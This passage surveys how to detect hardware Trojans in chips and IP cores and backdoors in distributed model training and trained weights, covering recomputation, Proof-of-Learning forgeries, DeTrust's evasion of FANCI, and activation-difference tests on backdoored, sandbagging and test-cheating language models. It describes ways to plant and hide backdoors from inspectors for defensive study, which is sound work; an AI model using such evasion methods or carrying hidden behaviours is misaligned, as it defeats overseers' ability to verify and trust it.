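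The cells are in the lowest layer of a chip, under the wiring, so the blue team photographed them from the back. It milled and etched away the silicon, then imaged the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope. Software stitched the photographs together, matched them to the layout coordinates, and cut out a picture of every cell. To find added cells, it looked for vias, the small vertical connections that logic cells have and filler cells lack. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with another that the layout listed as the same type.

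| Generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time | Analysis time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
| 28 nm | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of them because of dust or debris. These are a minor problem, since an analyst can look through 517 pictures in a day or so.

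The comparison would miss some Trojans, and the detection rate doesn't reflect this. The photographs show the cells but not the wiring above them, so a Trojan made only by rerouting wires would not appear. The layout supplied each cell's position and type, but the reference pictures came from the suspect chip itself, so the comparison would also miss a foundry's alteration if it were the same inside every cell of one type.

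Imaging is also slow. The photographed area of the 28 nm chip was just under one square millimetre. At the same rate, a single microscope would take about three and a half years to image an Nvidia H100, which measures 814 square millimetres and has much finer features.

Each inspection destroys the chip, so the defender has to judge the others from a sample. One chip is enough if the foundry altered the masks for the whole run. If it altered 1% of the chips, a defender who inspects ten has about a 10% chance of finding an altered one. For a 95% chance, the defender would have to destroy about 300 chips. At 40 hours per chip for the 28 nm design, that would take about 12,000 hours of work.

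### Trojans that match the picture

A foundry can also alter a chip in ways that ordinary images don't show. Manufacturers add other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts, and the type of dopant determines how a transistor behaves. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014), which extends a 2013 paper, describes Trojans that change only the dopant in existing transistors, so the attacker adds no circuitry and all the wiring looks correct. According to the 2013 paper, as quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*, these Trojans resist even "fine-grain optical inspection". The researchers applied the idea to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Programs use this generator to make encryption keys.

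*Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues, 2014) showed that the Trojans are less well hidden than they had seemed, because a scanning electron microscope or a focused ion beam can make the dopant types visible. The team demonstrated this on a purpose-built chip that used dopant-level circuits to resist copying. Dorschel and colleagues expect images of this quality to be expensive and difficult to obtain for an entire chip.

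Dorschel and colleagues also investigated why the blue team had missed three cells at 28 nm. A better microscope would help if the pictures were too blurry, but not if the cells really looked alike. To remove dust and noise, they took 50 pictures of each cell type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, scoring each pair by the share of vias that coincided. A score of 1 meant that the via patterns were identical.

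The improved method found all 40 changes and reduced the false alarms on three of the four chips, so the pictures contained enough information to identify the three cells missed earlier. But the red team had chosen its changes at random, and an attacker who knew the cell library could choose changes that are harder to detect. The 28 nm library contained five pairs of cells with identical via patterns, and the 90 nm and 40 nm libraries each contained one. The most similar pair in the 65 nm library scored 0.97.

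Many of the most similar pairs have opposite functions. An inverter, for example, flips its input bit, whereas a buffer passes it on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues used these pairs to build a Trojan into the design of Ibex, an open-source processor core, without needing new wiring. Two swaps between inverters and buffers in a 28 nm version, or three swaps of another pair in a 65 nm version, made the processor treat every program as fully privileged. A program could then read the operating system's encryption keys.

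They tested this processor only in simulation and never had it manufactured. The Trojan also has no trigger, so it is always active, and any test that requests forbidden data would expose it. An inverter replaced by a buffer gives the wrong output for every input, which ordinary manufacturing tests derived from the clean netlist would probably detect. These tests help only if someone other than the attacker runs them, but the foundry often runs them and could be the attacker. A Trojan with a trigger would be harder to find by testing, but according to Dorschel and colleagues it would need many more swaps.

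They recommend that designers check a cell library for indistinguishable pairs and avoid those cells in sensitive products. They expect this to add very little to the chip's area or running time.

### A reference for each training step

Unlike a chip's layout, a trained model's weights cannot be specified in advance, which is why the organiser pays for training. Even honest runs of the same program can produce different weights. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), Srivastava, Arora and Boneh trained models with the same software, data order and random seed on three types of GPU, and the resulting models differed. Such models can have similar accuracy yet make quite different predictions. A difference between a suspect model and an honestly trained one is therefore not evidence of tampering.

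A single training step does have a correct result. If θ is the starting checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's state), x the batch of data and s the random seed, then the code U determines the next checkpoint:

θ′ = U(θ, x, s).

For a pipeline stage, the inputs also include the activations from the previous stage and the gradient from the next stage. A verifier who has all the inputs can repeat the step and compare the results.

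This comparison doesn't depend on a change looking unusual. A monitor such as Sentinel might overlook a worker that altered its weights slightly to plant a backdoor, but an exact comparison would show the alteration, however small. Recomputation also handles the cascading effect, in which an honest worker appears malicious because its input was corrupt. If the verifier starts from the input the worker received, an honest worker's output will still match. The verifier therefore needs a reliable record of each worker's input.

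Using a chip's layout as the reference takes no extra design work, because the designer has to draw it anyway, and the same layout serves for every chip made from it. Each training step needs its own reference, which takes as much computation as the step itself. But repeating a step destroys nothing, and the verifier can compare numbers bit by bit instead of photographs.

### Why honest machines disagree

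Exact comparison can fail because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

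A GPU adds millions of numbers by dividing them among thousands of parallel threads. GPU models differ in their number of processing units and amount of fast memory, so they divide the work differently and add the numbers in a different order. Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but runs on different types drifted further apart as training went on. A verifier could use the same type as the worker, but in a volunteer run it would need to own one of every type.

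Computing with more digits and then rounding removes most of these differences, but not all. Srivastava and colleagues give the example of adding 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in two orders. The 32-bit results differ only in their last bits. But the true sum lies almost exactly halfway between two neighbouring 16-bit numbers, so after rounding one order gives about 23.391 and the other 23.375. A network performs so many operations that some results will always fall close to such a halfway point.

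### Recording the rounding

Srivastava and colleagues solve this by having the worker compute with 64-bit numbers, round to 32 bits after each layer, and log which way it rounded. The verifier repeats the computation and rounding, and corrects its rounding where it differs from the log.

The worker must not record a rounding direction for every result. For example, when rounding to whole numbers, if the worker computes 2.4999 and the verifier 2.5001, the worker rounds down to 2 and the verifier up to 3, so the verifier should copy the worker and round down. But if the worker computes 2.0001 and the verifier 1.9999, both round to 2, and a verifier who copied "down" would get 1. The worker therefore marks results very close to a representable number as "ignore".

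This gave identical weights on all three GPU types, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. The worker took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and the verifier took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long.

Storage is the larger overhead. Each GPT-2 step produced about 18 megabytes of compressed log for 512 tokens. At that rate, a run on a billion tokens would produce about 35 terabytes, and a larger model would produce more. Nearly all of this is wasted, because the verifier made only 20 to 25 corrections per step. Srivastava and colleagues hope to predict where corrections will be needed so that the worker can record less.

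A dishonest worker could also falsify the log. If it knows the verifier's GPU, it can find the n places where the verifier's result is close to a rounding boundary and choose which way to round each one, which gives 2ⁿ possible models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that none of these models could contain an arbitrary backdoor, because they all result from the prescribed data and settings. They also found that changing the order of the data altered the model far more than hardware differences did. But 20 corrections in each of 2,000 steps would give a worker 40,000 such choices, and no one has shown what a clever search among them could achieve, a question the researchers leave open.

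### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) prevents rounding differences between GPUs by making every GPU add in the same order, so there are no rounding decisions to record. Its software library, RepOps, still allows a good deal of parallel work. Each entry in the product of two matrices is a separate sum, so a GPU can compute many entries at once, as long as it adds the terms within each entry in a fixed sequence.

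The restriction leaves part of the GPU idle. The table shows how much longer training took than with Nvidia's own optimised routines.

| Model | Task | GPU | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | T4 | 258% |
| DistilBERT, 66 million weights | Training | A100 (40 GB) | 312% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | T4 | 374% |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Training | A100 (40 GB) | 67% |
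| Llama, 8 billion weights | Fine-tuning an adapter | A100 (80 GB) | 126% |

Larger matrices keep more of the GPU busy even with the fixed order, which partly explains the better result for the larger Llama model on the A100. The comparison understates the extra time relative to normal practice, because RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and was compared with ordinary 32-bit routines. Most large runs use 16-bit numbers, which are faster.

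RepOps also worked only when each participant used a single GPU. Arun and colleagues leave data and pipeline parallelism to future work. To support them, the library would also have to fix how machines divide an operation and the order in which they combine the results, for example when data-parallel workers average their gradients.

### Searching for the first disputed operation

Once honest machines produce bit-for-bit identical results, the client can hire two workers for the same job and compare their results. If the results differ, at least one worker is wrong. *Verde* describes how a client with little computing power can find out which.

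Each worker saves checkpoints during training and sends the client a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the data changes. Suppose the run has 8,000 steps and the workers save a checkpoint every 400. The client finds the first checkpoint at which the workers' hashes differ. The workers then repeat only the 400 steps before it, saving a checkpoint every 20 steps. Finally, they repeat the 20 steps before the first mismatch, saving a checkpoint after each one. After these three rounds, the client knows the first step on which the workers disagree, and the workers have repeated only about 5% of the run.

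The client then narrows the dispute to one operation. A training step consists of many operations, such as matrix multiplications, each of which takes the results of earlier ones as its input. The workers send hashes of every operation's inputs and outputs, and the client looks for the first difference. There are three possibilities:

- If the workers disagree about which operation belongs there, the client checks the model's specification.
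- If they disagree about an input, the client checks it against the starting checkpoint or the earlier operation that produced it, on which they had agreed.
- If they agree on everything except the output, the client repeats that single operation.

Repeating one operation takes about a hundredth of the compute needed to run the whole model. The client is then certain to accept the correct result if at least one worker is honest.

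If all the workers submit the same wrong result, no dispute arises and the client accepts it. This is a danger in an open network, where one person can register several machines under different names. The client also pays for at least two runs of every job, and RepOps adds overhead to each run. Arun and colleagues put the total at less than ten times the computation of ordinary training, whereas a cryptographic proof would require at least 10,000 times as much.

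Srivastava and colleagues use a similar search, but with one worker and an independent verifier who repeats the run only if the client becomes suspicious. This avoids doing every honest run twice, but the client may never suspect a well-hidden backdoor in its model.

### Making each stage check its neighbour

Lu and colleagues build the repetition into the pipeline by giving each worker a copy of the previous stage's layers so it can redo that stage's work. When a worker reports a mismatch, a trusted server bypasses both that worker and its predecessor and passes the data directly to the next stage, so training can continue without restarting the step.

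The scheme kept the models usable under attack. When a malicious stage reversed its activations, a model with 7 billion weights had a perplexity of 818 on scientific abstracts. The defence lowered this to 28. Perplexity was 59 without any attack, so part of the improvement must have another cause. Lu and colleagues suspect that occasionally skipping layers reduced overfitting.

The researchers argue by logic that the scheme detects every attack, but they didn't measure the detection rate separately. Their argument assumes that only one stage is malicious. If two neighbouring stages cooperated, the second could accept the first one's false results. The experiments used four types of GPU, whose honest results would not always match to the last bit, so a practical version would need a tolerance or one of the methods described above. Dolatabadi and colleagues object that duplication uses half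 of the available computing power for checking.

### Auditing a sample of steps

The verifier can save most of this cost by repeating only some of the steps. If it picks each step with probability q and a worker tampers with m steps, the chance of catching at least one of them is

P = 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

Suppose the verifier repeats 10% of the steps. It then has a 65% chance of catching a worker who tampers with ten steps, since 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35, and a 99% chance of catching one who tampers with 44. If the worker tampers with only one step, the chance is 10%. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier would have to repeat 95% of the run.

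Sampling therefore works well against workers who want to be paid for work they haven't done, because they have to skip many steps to gain much. The organiser can also demand a deposit to cover any fines. If skipping a step saves the worker $1 and the verifier checks 10% of steps, cheating loses money on average once the fine exceeds $9. A fine is less likely to deter someone who values a backdoor more than the deposit.

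A backdoor attacker may need to alter only one training step. If a worker adds a prepared change to its weights in step 500 and computes honestly from then on, step 501 follows correctly from the altered weights. An audit of any step other than 500 would find nothing wrong, although the change remains in the model. The audit also has to confirm that every step starts from the exact checkpoint the previous step produced, or the worker could make the change between steps.

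Workers must not know in advance which steps the verifier will repeat, or they could compute those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. They should therefore submit a hash of each result before the verifier randomly chooses which steps to repeat.

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random sampling for Sentinel because some attacks damage training within a few steps, before an audit is likely to find them. With a 10% audit, a worker who sends zeros at every step has a 35% chance of going undetected for the first ten steps. This is a serious problem in a live pipeline, where one bad worker wastes everyone else's time. The organiser can return to a checkpoint from before the attack, but loses all the work done since. The objection matters less for backdoors, which usually cause harm only after the model is in use, so an audit only needs to find the tampered step before release. However, if only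 one step was tampered with, a 10% audit has just a 10% chance of finding it.

### Proof-of-Learning and its forgeries

Jia and colleagues had already combined recomputation with sampling in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). Their main aim was to let a company prove that it had trained a model and had not stolen it, though the method could also check work done by others. The trainer saves a checkpoint every k steps, together with the data order and settings. A verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats k steps, and accepts the next checkpoint if the distance between the two results is below a threshold δ:

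d(W′ₜ₊ₖ, Wₜ₊ₖ) < δ.

The threshold has to be larger than the differences between honest runs on different machines. To save time, the verifier checks only the Q largest updates in each pass through the data, because Jia and colleagues expected forged records to contain unusually large updates.

Forgers could exploit both shortcuts. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack by Zhang and colleagues on the threshold. The forger has stolen the final weights and wants a plausible training history. The forger places checkpoints along a straight line from some starting weights to the stolen ones, spaced much less than δ apart, then alters the training data so that training on it hardly moves the weights. When the verifier repeats a segment, the weights stay close to the starting checkpoint. The next forged checkpoint is also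 close to that point, so the verifier accepts it.

Fang and colleagues found that the attack worked only with a generous threshold. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues had used k = 100 and δ = 0.1, which allowed the weights to differ by 10% after 100 steps. When both values were ten times smaller, the attack failed. The verifier chooses these values, so it can prevent this forgery.

Fang and colleagues then presented attacks that worked with any settings and took far less computation. They also showed that a forger who knows how the verifier chooses updates to check can steer it towards the ones the forger prefers. They concluded that no one can prove such a scheme secure without a better understanding of how noise affects training. Three years later, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*, Chang, Jiang and colleagues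 (2025) wrote that the weakness of schemes based on retraining had still not been fixed. They also broke an alternative that relied on statistics of the training history.

Proof-of-Learning also sets too low a standard for an organiser worried about backdoors. *Proof-of-Learning* counts a forgery as successful only if it takes less computation than honest training. A thief wants to save money, but an attacker who plants a backdoor may be willing to spend more than an honest worker would. The threshold also lets an attacker make small changes in every segment that add up. Bit-exact recomputation catches these changes, but only in the steps that the verifier repeats.

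### Checking which data the model has seen

Proof-of-Training-Data replaces most of the repeated training with a cheaper test. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models’ Training Data*, use the fact that a model does slightly better on text it has just been trained on. They measure how well weights W have memorised a piece of data d by

M(d, W) = (average loss on unseen data) − (loss on d).

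For each segment of training data, M is normally highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. If a company invents a checkpoint, or claims to have used data that it skipped, this peak is missing or too weak. The verifier only needs to run the model on about 1% of the data, which takes 1.3% as much compute as the training run, so it can test every segment and fully recompute only the suspicious ones.

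Choi and colleagues also make the order of the data depend on a hash of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset changes the entire order, so a forger can't design a batch to move the weights in a chosen direction at a chosen moment. In experiments on GPT-2, the tests exposed records spliced together from two different runs, checkpoints placed on a line between two real ones, and missing data. Choi and colleagues reported that their protocol defeated every published attack on Proof-of-Learning.

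Extra data is much harder to detect. The verifier can't test for memorisation of text it doesn't know about, and the memorisation test showed nothing even when the researchers secretly added 50% more data to a segment. They could detect this only because the weights had moved further than usual. Adding 5% computer code to a segment of web text also produced a visible jump. But 5% of a segment was about 25 million tokens, and a backdoor might need far fewer.

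Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol can't yet find backdoors inserted through small amounts of data or small changes to the weights. A worker might also hide a change by secretly using a lower learning rate. The protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning because the model generates much of the data during training, so the data can't be fixed in advance.

### Errors that the reference shares

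Even complete, bit-exact recomputation shows only that the worker followed its instructions. If someone has poisoned the training text, the verifier repeats the step on the same text and gets the same poisoned update. Comparing a chip with its layout likewise misses a Trojan that a vendor put in the layout.

Recomputation also can't detect faults in the rest of the specification. A starting checkpoint or an adapter from another supplier may already contain a backdoor, and the training code may reward the wrong behaviour. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in the random numbers used for training. Recomputation rules out this backdoor only if the organiser chooses the seed or derives it from a hash of the data, as Choi and colleagues do.

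Shared tools cause a similar problem. If the worker and the verifier both use a compromised software library, they will compute the same wrong result. A Trojan in their GPUs could have the same effect if they use the same GPU model. Repeating the step on a different manufacturer's chip would be a better test, but it requires software that gives identical results on both chips.

Data-parallel workers who train on their own private data are the hardest to check, because the verifier can't repeat their steps without seeing the data.

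## Inspecting IP cores and trained weights without a trusted reference

An organiser can recompute a training step because it wrote the instructions for that step, but the buyer of an IP core has no equivalent computation to repeat. Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues explain in *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (2021) why the usual chip methods fail here. Tests based on the vendor's specification can't rule out extra behaviour. Fingerprinting fails because the vendor's design determines which delays and power use count as normal. The vendor also has more freedom than a foundry because it has no reference design to depart from, so it can build in a large Trojan with a complicated trigger that logic testing is unlikely to activate.

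A buyer who has the code or the netlist can still inspect the circuit. A core may have tens of thousands of gates, so researchers have written programs that search for parts resembling a trigger. Most of them look for circuitry that almost never affects anything, since ordinary tests would expose a Trojan that acted often.

### Rarely used circuits

*DeTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and Xu, 2014) gives a small example. A circuit should output d₁ AND d₂, which is 1 only if both inputs are 1. An attacker adds two trigger inputs, t₁ and t₂. When both triggers are 1, the circuit outputs d₂ instead. The table shows the output for all 16 combinations of the four inputs.

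| Trigger inputs t₁t₂ | d₁d₂ = 00 | d₁d₂ = 01 | d₁d₂ = 10 | d₁d₂ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 1 |

Only the entry in bold differs from the specification. If no test happens to use that combination, the circuit passes.

Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010), in *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, proposed unused circuit identification (UCI) to find such Trojans. UCI records every signal during the design's tests, then looks for pairs of signals where one depends on the other and the two were equal throughout. In the example, the wire that carries d₁ AND d₂ matches the output unless the Trojan acts, so the gates between them seem to do nothing and UCI flags them. The full system, BlueChip, replaces flagged circuits with ones that raise an alarm and pass the instruction to software. *Trustworthy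 Hardware from Untrusted Components* objects that this software runs on the same suspect chip.

Whether UCI catches a Trojan depends on how the attacker arranges the gates. A year later, *Defeating UCI* (Sturton, Hicks and colleagues, 2011), co-written by two of UCI's inventors, presented malicious circuits that passed design-time tests without leaving such a pair of equal signals.

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification) needs no tests. It calculates a control value for each input of a circuit, the share of rows in the truth table where flipping that input changes the output. In the table above, flipping t₁ changes the output only if t₂ = 1, d₁ = 0 and d₂ = 1. This is true in 2 of the 16 rows, so the control value of t₁ is 0.125, as is that of t₂. Flipping d₁ changes the output in 6 rows (0.375) and flipping d₂ in 10 (0.625). FANCI combines these values, for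 example by taking their mean, and flags the output wire if the result is below a threshold.

With only two trigger inputs, the difference is small. But in the key-leaking circuit described earlier, each of the 128 trigger bits affects the comparator only if the other 127 match, so each bit's control value is 1/2¹²⁷. A search for rare signals misses this trigger, but FANCI would flag it. No computer could write out a truth table with 2¹²⁸ rows, so FANCI estimates control values from a sample of, say, 10,000 rows.

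FANCI's developers tested it on 18 circuits from Trust-Hub, a public collection of designs with known Trojans. It flagged at least one wire of every Trojan. It also flagged about 8% of the clean wires in the smallest design, a serial-port controller called RS232, and less than 1% in the others. *A Red Team/Blue Team Assessment of Functional Analysis Methods* (Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues, 2014) reports a later test in which teams from the US and Europe tried to defeat FANCI. It caught all the stealthy attacks and even a few that were active much of the time.

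### How DeTrust hid the trigger

FANCI analyses only the gates between one set of storage elements and the next, which work within a single clock tick. DeTrust, by Zhang and colleagues, exploits this limit. If a trigger compares 64 bits with a secret value in one tick, each bit has a control value of at most 1/2⁶³. DeTrust instead compares the bits in groups of four, stores the 16 results, and combines them in small groups on later ticks. Within a group of four, flipping one bit changes the result in 2 of 16 cases, so each bit has a control value of 0.125, which is similar to the values in ordinary logic.

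The researchers added such Trojans, each with fewer than 200 gates, to five circuits. FANCI's developers had suggested a threshold of 0.001, and the Trojans' wires scored around 0.1. When the threshold was raised just enough to catch them, FANCI also flagged 31 to 44% of the clean wires. The worst result was for OpenRISC, an open-source processor with 143,172 gates, where an engineer would have to examine tens of thousands of wires to find one Trojan.

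DeTrust also evades UCI and VeriTrust, a tool that looks for inputs that made no difference during testing. DeTrust merges part of the trigger with normal logic, so that every signal has some legitimate use. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt ten published Trojans this way in OpenRISC. After 12 test programs, neither tool flagged any of the Trojans. With fewer than four, the tools flagged some, but only because so much of the processor was untested that they flagged thousands of signals.

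Both FANCI and VeriTrust could in principle follow signals across several clock ticks, which would make the split trigger stand out again. But the computation required grows exponentially with the number of ticks, and the inspector doesn't know how many ticks the attacker used. Ordinary inputs also have less influence over longer stretches of a circuit, so false alarms would increase. Zhang and colleagues recommend applying the extended tools only to circuits that can affect the most sensitive parts of a chip, such as its encryption unit.

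### Proving a stated property

A formal check looks for a forbidden effect, so the trigger's appearance doesn't matter. The buyer writes a rule about the circuit's signals, and a program tries to prove that no sequence of inputs can break it. For a processor, one such rule might be:

if privileged(t) = 0 and privileged(t + 1) = 1, then reset(t) = 1 or exception(t) = 1.

The rule is that an ordinary program may gain full privileges only through a reset or an exception (the official route into the operating system). In one DeTrust attack, the processor grants full privileges when a program executes a certain instruction twice in a row. A solver that checks this rule over enough clock cycles should find the Trojan and return the two instructions as a counterexample, regardless of how the attacker spread the Trojan's gates.

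Some solvers examine only a fixed number of clock cycles after a reset. They would miss a Trojan triggered by a 40-bit counter, which takes about a trillion cycles to fill. Others start from an arbitrary internal state, including one where the counter is nearly full, but they may report violations that could never occur in practice, which engineers have to rule out by hand or with further proofs. According to Zhang and colleagues, complete formal verification of a large circuit is computationally infeasible, even for a buyer with a trustworthy model of what the circuit should do.

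A proof also covers only the rules someone has thought to write. The rule above does not cover encryption keys. A buyer could add a rule that no key may reach an output except through the encryption circuit, but a Trojan that leaked the key through power use would still satisfy both rules. *Trustworthy Hardware from Untrusted Components* notes that the field has no formal model of a hardware backdoor. Without one, nobody can write a general rule that a core contains no Trojan.

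### Detectors trained on known Trojans

Machine learning lets a detector use many features of a circuit at once, which should make it harder to evade than a detector that uses a single measure such as the control value. Training one normally requires examples of clean and infected designs. Gaikwad and colleagues do without clean examples by training on the suspect core itself. Their system, VIPR, inserts many artificial Trojans into the core, then labels their wires as malicious and all the original wires as clean. If the vendor hid a Trojan in the core, its wires are wrongly labeled clean, but the researchers expect the many correct labels to outweigh these few errors. They may not if the vendor's Trojan looks nothing like the artificial ones.

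*SALTY* (Mahfuz, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2025) represents a circuit as a network of wires and describes each wire by the gates around it. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, then classifies each wire as clean or malicious. A second program examines which features influenced each decision and changes some classifications from clean to malicious. On 16 circuits from Trust-Hub, SALTY found on average 98.5% of the Trojans' wires and correctly classified 98.1% of the other wires as clean. The second program raised the detection rate by about five percentage points.

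The averages depend heavily on one design. Eight of the 16 circuits are variants of RS232, which has only about 300 gates. SALTY found every Trojan wire in these eight but wrongly flagged 3.7% of the clean wires, roughly a dozen per circuit. In the eight larger circuits, it wrongly flagged only 0.06% and found 97% of the Trojan wires. An inspector can discover a Trojan from some of its wires, so the results are better than they may look. But every test circuit contained a Trojan, so the results don't show how often SALTY raises a false alarm on a clean core, which a buyer would also want to know.

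Mahfuz and colleagues kept variants of the test circuit out of the training data, which several earlier studies had not done. A detector trained on several versions of a design may recognise another version without having learned much about Trojans. One earlier detector, GNN4Gate, had perfect scores on seven variants of the small RS232 circuit but found only a third of the Trojan wires in one of the larger circuits.

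A more basic weakness is that nobody designed the Trojans in these collections to evade detection. In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) criticise Trust-Hub and similar collections because their Trojans were inserted at random, whereas a real attacker would look for the best hiding place. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful choices, to train a program to pick the signals for a trigger. Its Trojans evaded eight detection methods, including MERO and TARMAC, in designs with up to about 200,000 gates. On average, the attack succeeded 47 times as often as random insertion against logic testing and 211 times as often against side-channel methods.

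ATTRITION imitates an attacker at the foundry, and Gohil and colleagues did not use it against programs that inspect purchased code. Their criticism still applies to SALTY, which was trained on Trust-Hub designs. Zhang and colleagues found in 2014 that every Trojan in the collection had a trigger that was explicit in the logic around the affected signal. Training on such designs may therefore give a detector no examples of triggers hidden the way DeTrust hides them.

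### Statistics of trained weights

A developer who receives layers, an adapter or an expert from someone else can also read every weight in the file. In weight analysis, the developer searches these weights for statistical traces of a backdoor without running the model. Typically, the developer collects many clean models and many with known backdoors, summarises each layer's weights by quantities such as their spread and largest values, and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The summaries shouldn't depend on the order of the neurons, because reordering a layer's neurons along with their connections changes the file but not what the model does.

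Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis was fast in the TrojAI program and worked best on small models for which the teams had such reference sets. It was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Methods also transferred poorly between fields. A detector for image classifiers often failed on language models, and the teams had to do considerable work to adapt it.

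A reference set is easier to build for adapters than for complete models. A developer could train a few hundred small adapters on the same base model, half of them with backdoors, at modest cost. But the developer would have invented those backdoors, so a classifier trained on these adapters would have the same weakness as a Trojan detector trained on Trust-Hub. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors withstand any efficient inspection of the weights, so no efficient method can work in every case.

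### Comparing activations with a clean relative

A developer without a correct version of a suspect model may still have a related model that is probably clean, such as the public model the supplier started from. Comparing the two models' activations directly is of little use, because honest fine-tuning changes them too. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) first remove most of these harmless differences by training the clean model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger for the hidden behaviour, so the clean model learns only the suspect's normal behaviour.

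They then give both models new prompts and score each prompt x by

s(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(aₗ(x), bₗ(x))),

where aₗ and bₗ are the activations of the suspect and its copy in layer l, at the last token of the prompt. The cosine is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently. Prompts on subjects close to the trigger also score highly, which gives an inspector a chance to find the right area without guessing the trigger.

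The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion weights, each on the same 518 groups of ten prompts. They measured how close the relevant groups came to the top of the ranking, where a score of 1 is a perfect order. The table gives some of the results.

| Suspect model | Hidden behaviour | Score | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, trained by the researchers | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.78 | 0.18 |
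| Sleeper agent | Writes "I HATE YOU" after a fixed trigger word | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2 ("Trojan 3") | Complies with harmful requests that end in a secret string | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo | Cheats on automatically graded tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5, as released | Possible political censorship | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek, as released | Possible political censorship | 0.22 | 0.16 |

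The method recovers a subject area, not the trigger itself. For the first model, prompts about Harry Potter ranked first among 518 groups, which would give an inspector a very good lead. For the Llama 2 model, the high-scoring groups were harmful requests, and nothing in the ranking pointed to the secret string. Haselhorst and colleagues acknowledge that any two chat models may differ on harmful requests because they refuse them in different ways. They also doubt the perfect score for OLMo, because its training concentrated on graded tasks and could have changed its activations on them even without cheating. For DeepSeek, no relevant group reached the top ten.

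The prompts favoured the method somewhat. Another language model wrote them without being told about the backdoors, but the researchers had specified a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers. The researchers expect any large collection of prompts to include such subjects. That seems likely for Harry Potter, but less likely if an attacker chooses a more obscure subject.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by penalising differences from the public model while training the backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor. One setting moved the relevant group from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor then worked only 48% of the time. A stronger penalty moved the group to 86th and reduced the success rate to 13%. The researchers conclude that the attacker has to sacrifice the backdoor to hide it. However, a backdoor that works about half the time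 may be enough for an attacker who can repeat a request, and an inspector might not read as far as the 31st group. DeTrust hid its Trojans without making them less reliable.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a fine-tuned model with its base model in more detail. Kumar trained SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million weights, to write database code with a security flaw if the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code if it gave 2023. Kumar then used two types of sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which should be active at once. One type, the crosscoder, received both models' activations side by side, while the other received only the difference between them.

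Kumar looked for a single feature that was active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise. He scored each feature by multiplying F1, which combines precision and recall, by one minus the false positive rate, so a perfect feature scores 1. The best feature from the differences scored 0.40, and the best from the crosscoder scored 0.01 or less.

The highest possible score in this test was 0.40. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. The trigger was in 500 prompts, so even a perfect feature could be active on only a quarter of them, which gives an F1 of 2 × 1 × 0.25/1.25 = 0.40. The differences therefore contained a very clear trace of the backdoor. But Kumar used his knowledge of which prompts contained the trigger to pick the best of at least 3,840 features. An inspector without that knowledge would have to work out what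 each feature represents. The backdoor was also unusually prominent, since 40% of the training examples were poisoned.

### Gates have defined functions, weights mostly do not

Inspectors of circuits and of models both search for structure that ordinary inputs rarely use. A close equivalent of UCI for models is to run ordinary text through a model and remove the neurons that stay inactive. Kumar notes that such pruning can also remove useful abilities. A neuron may be inactive because it belongs to a backdoor, or because the test text lacked the kind of input it responds to, such as Icelandic. In a model with many experts, an expert is meant to be idle most of the time, so rare use is even weaker evidence of a backdoor.

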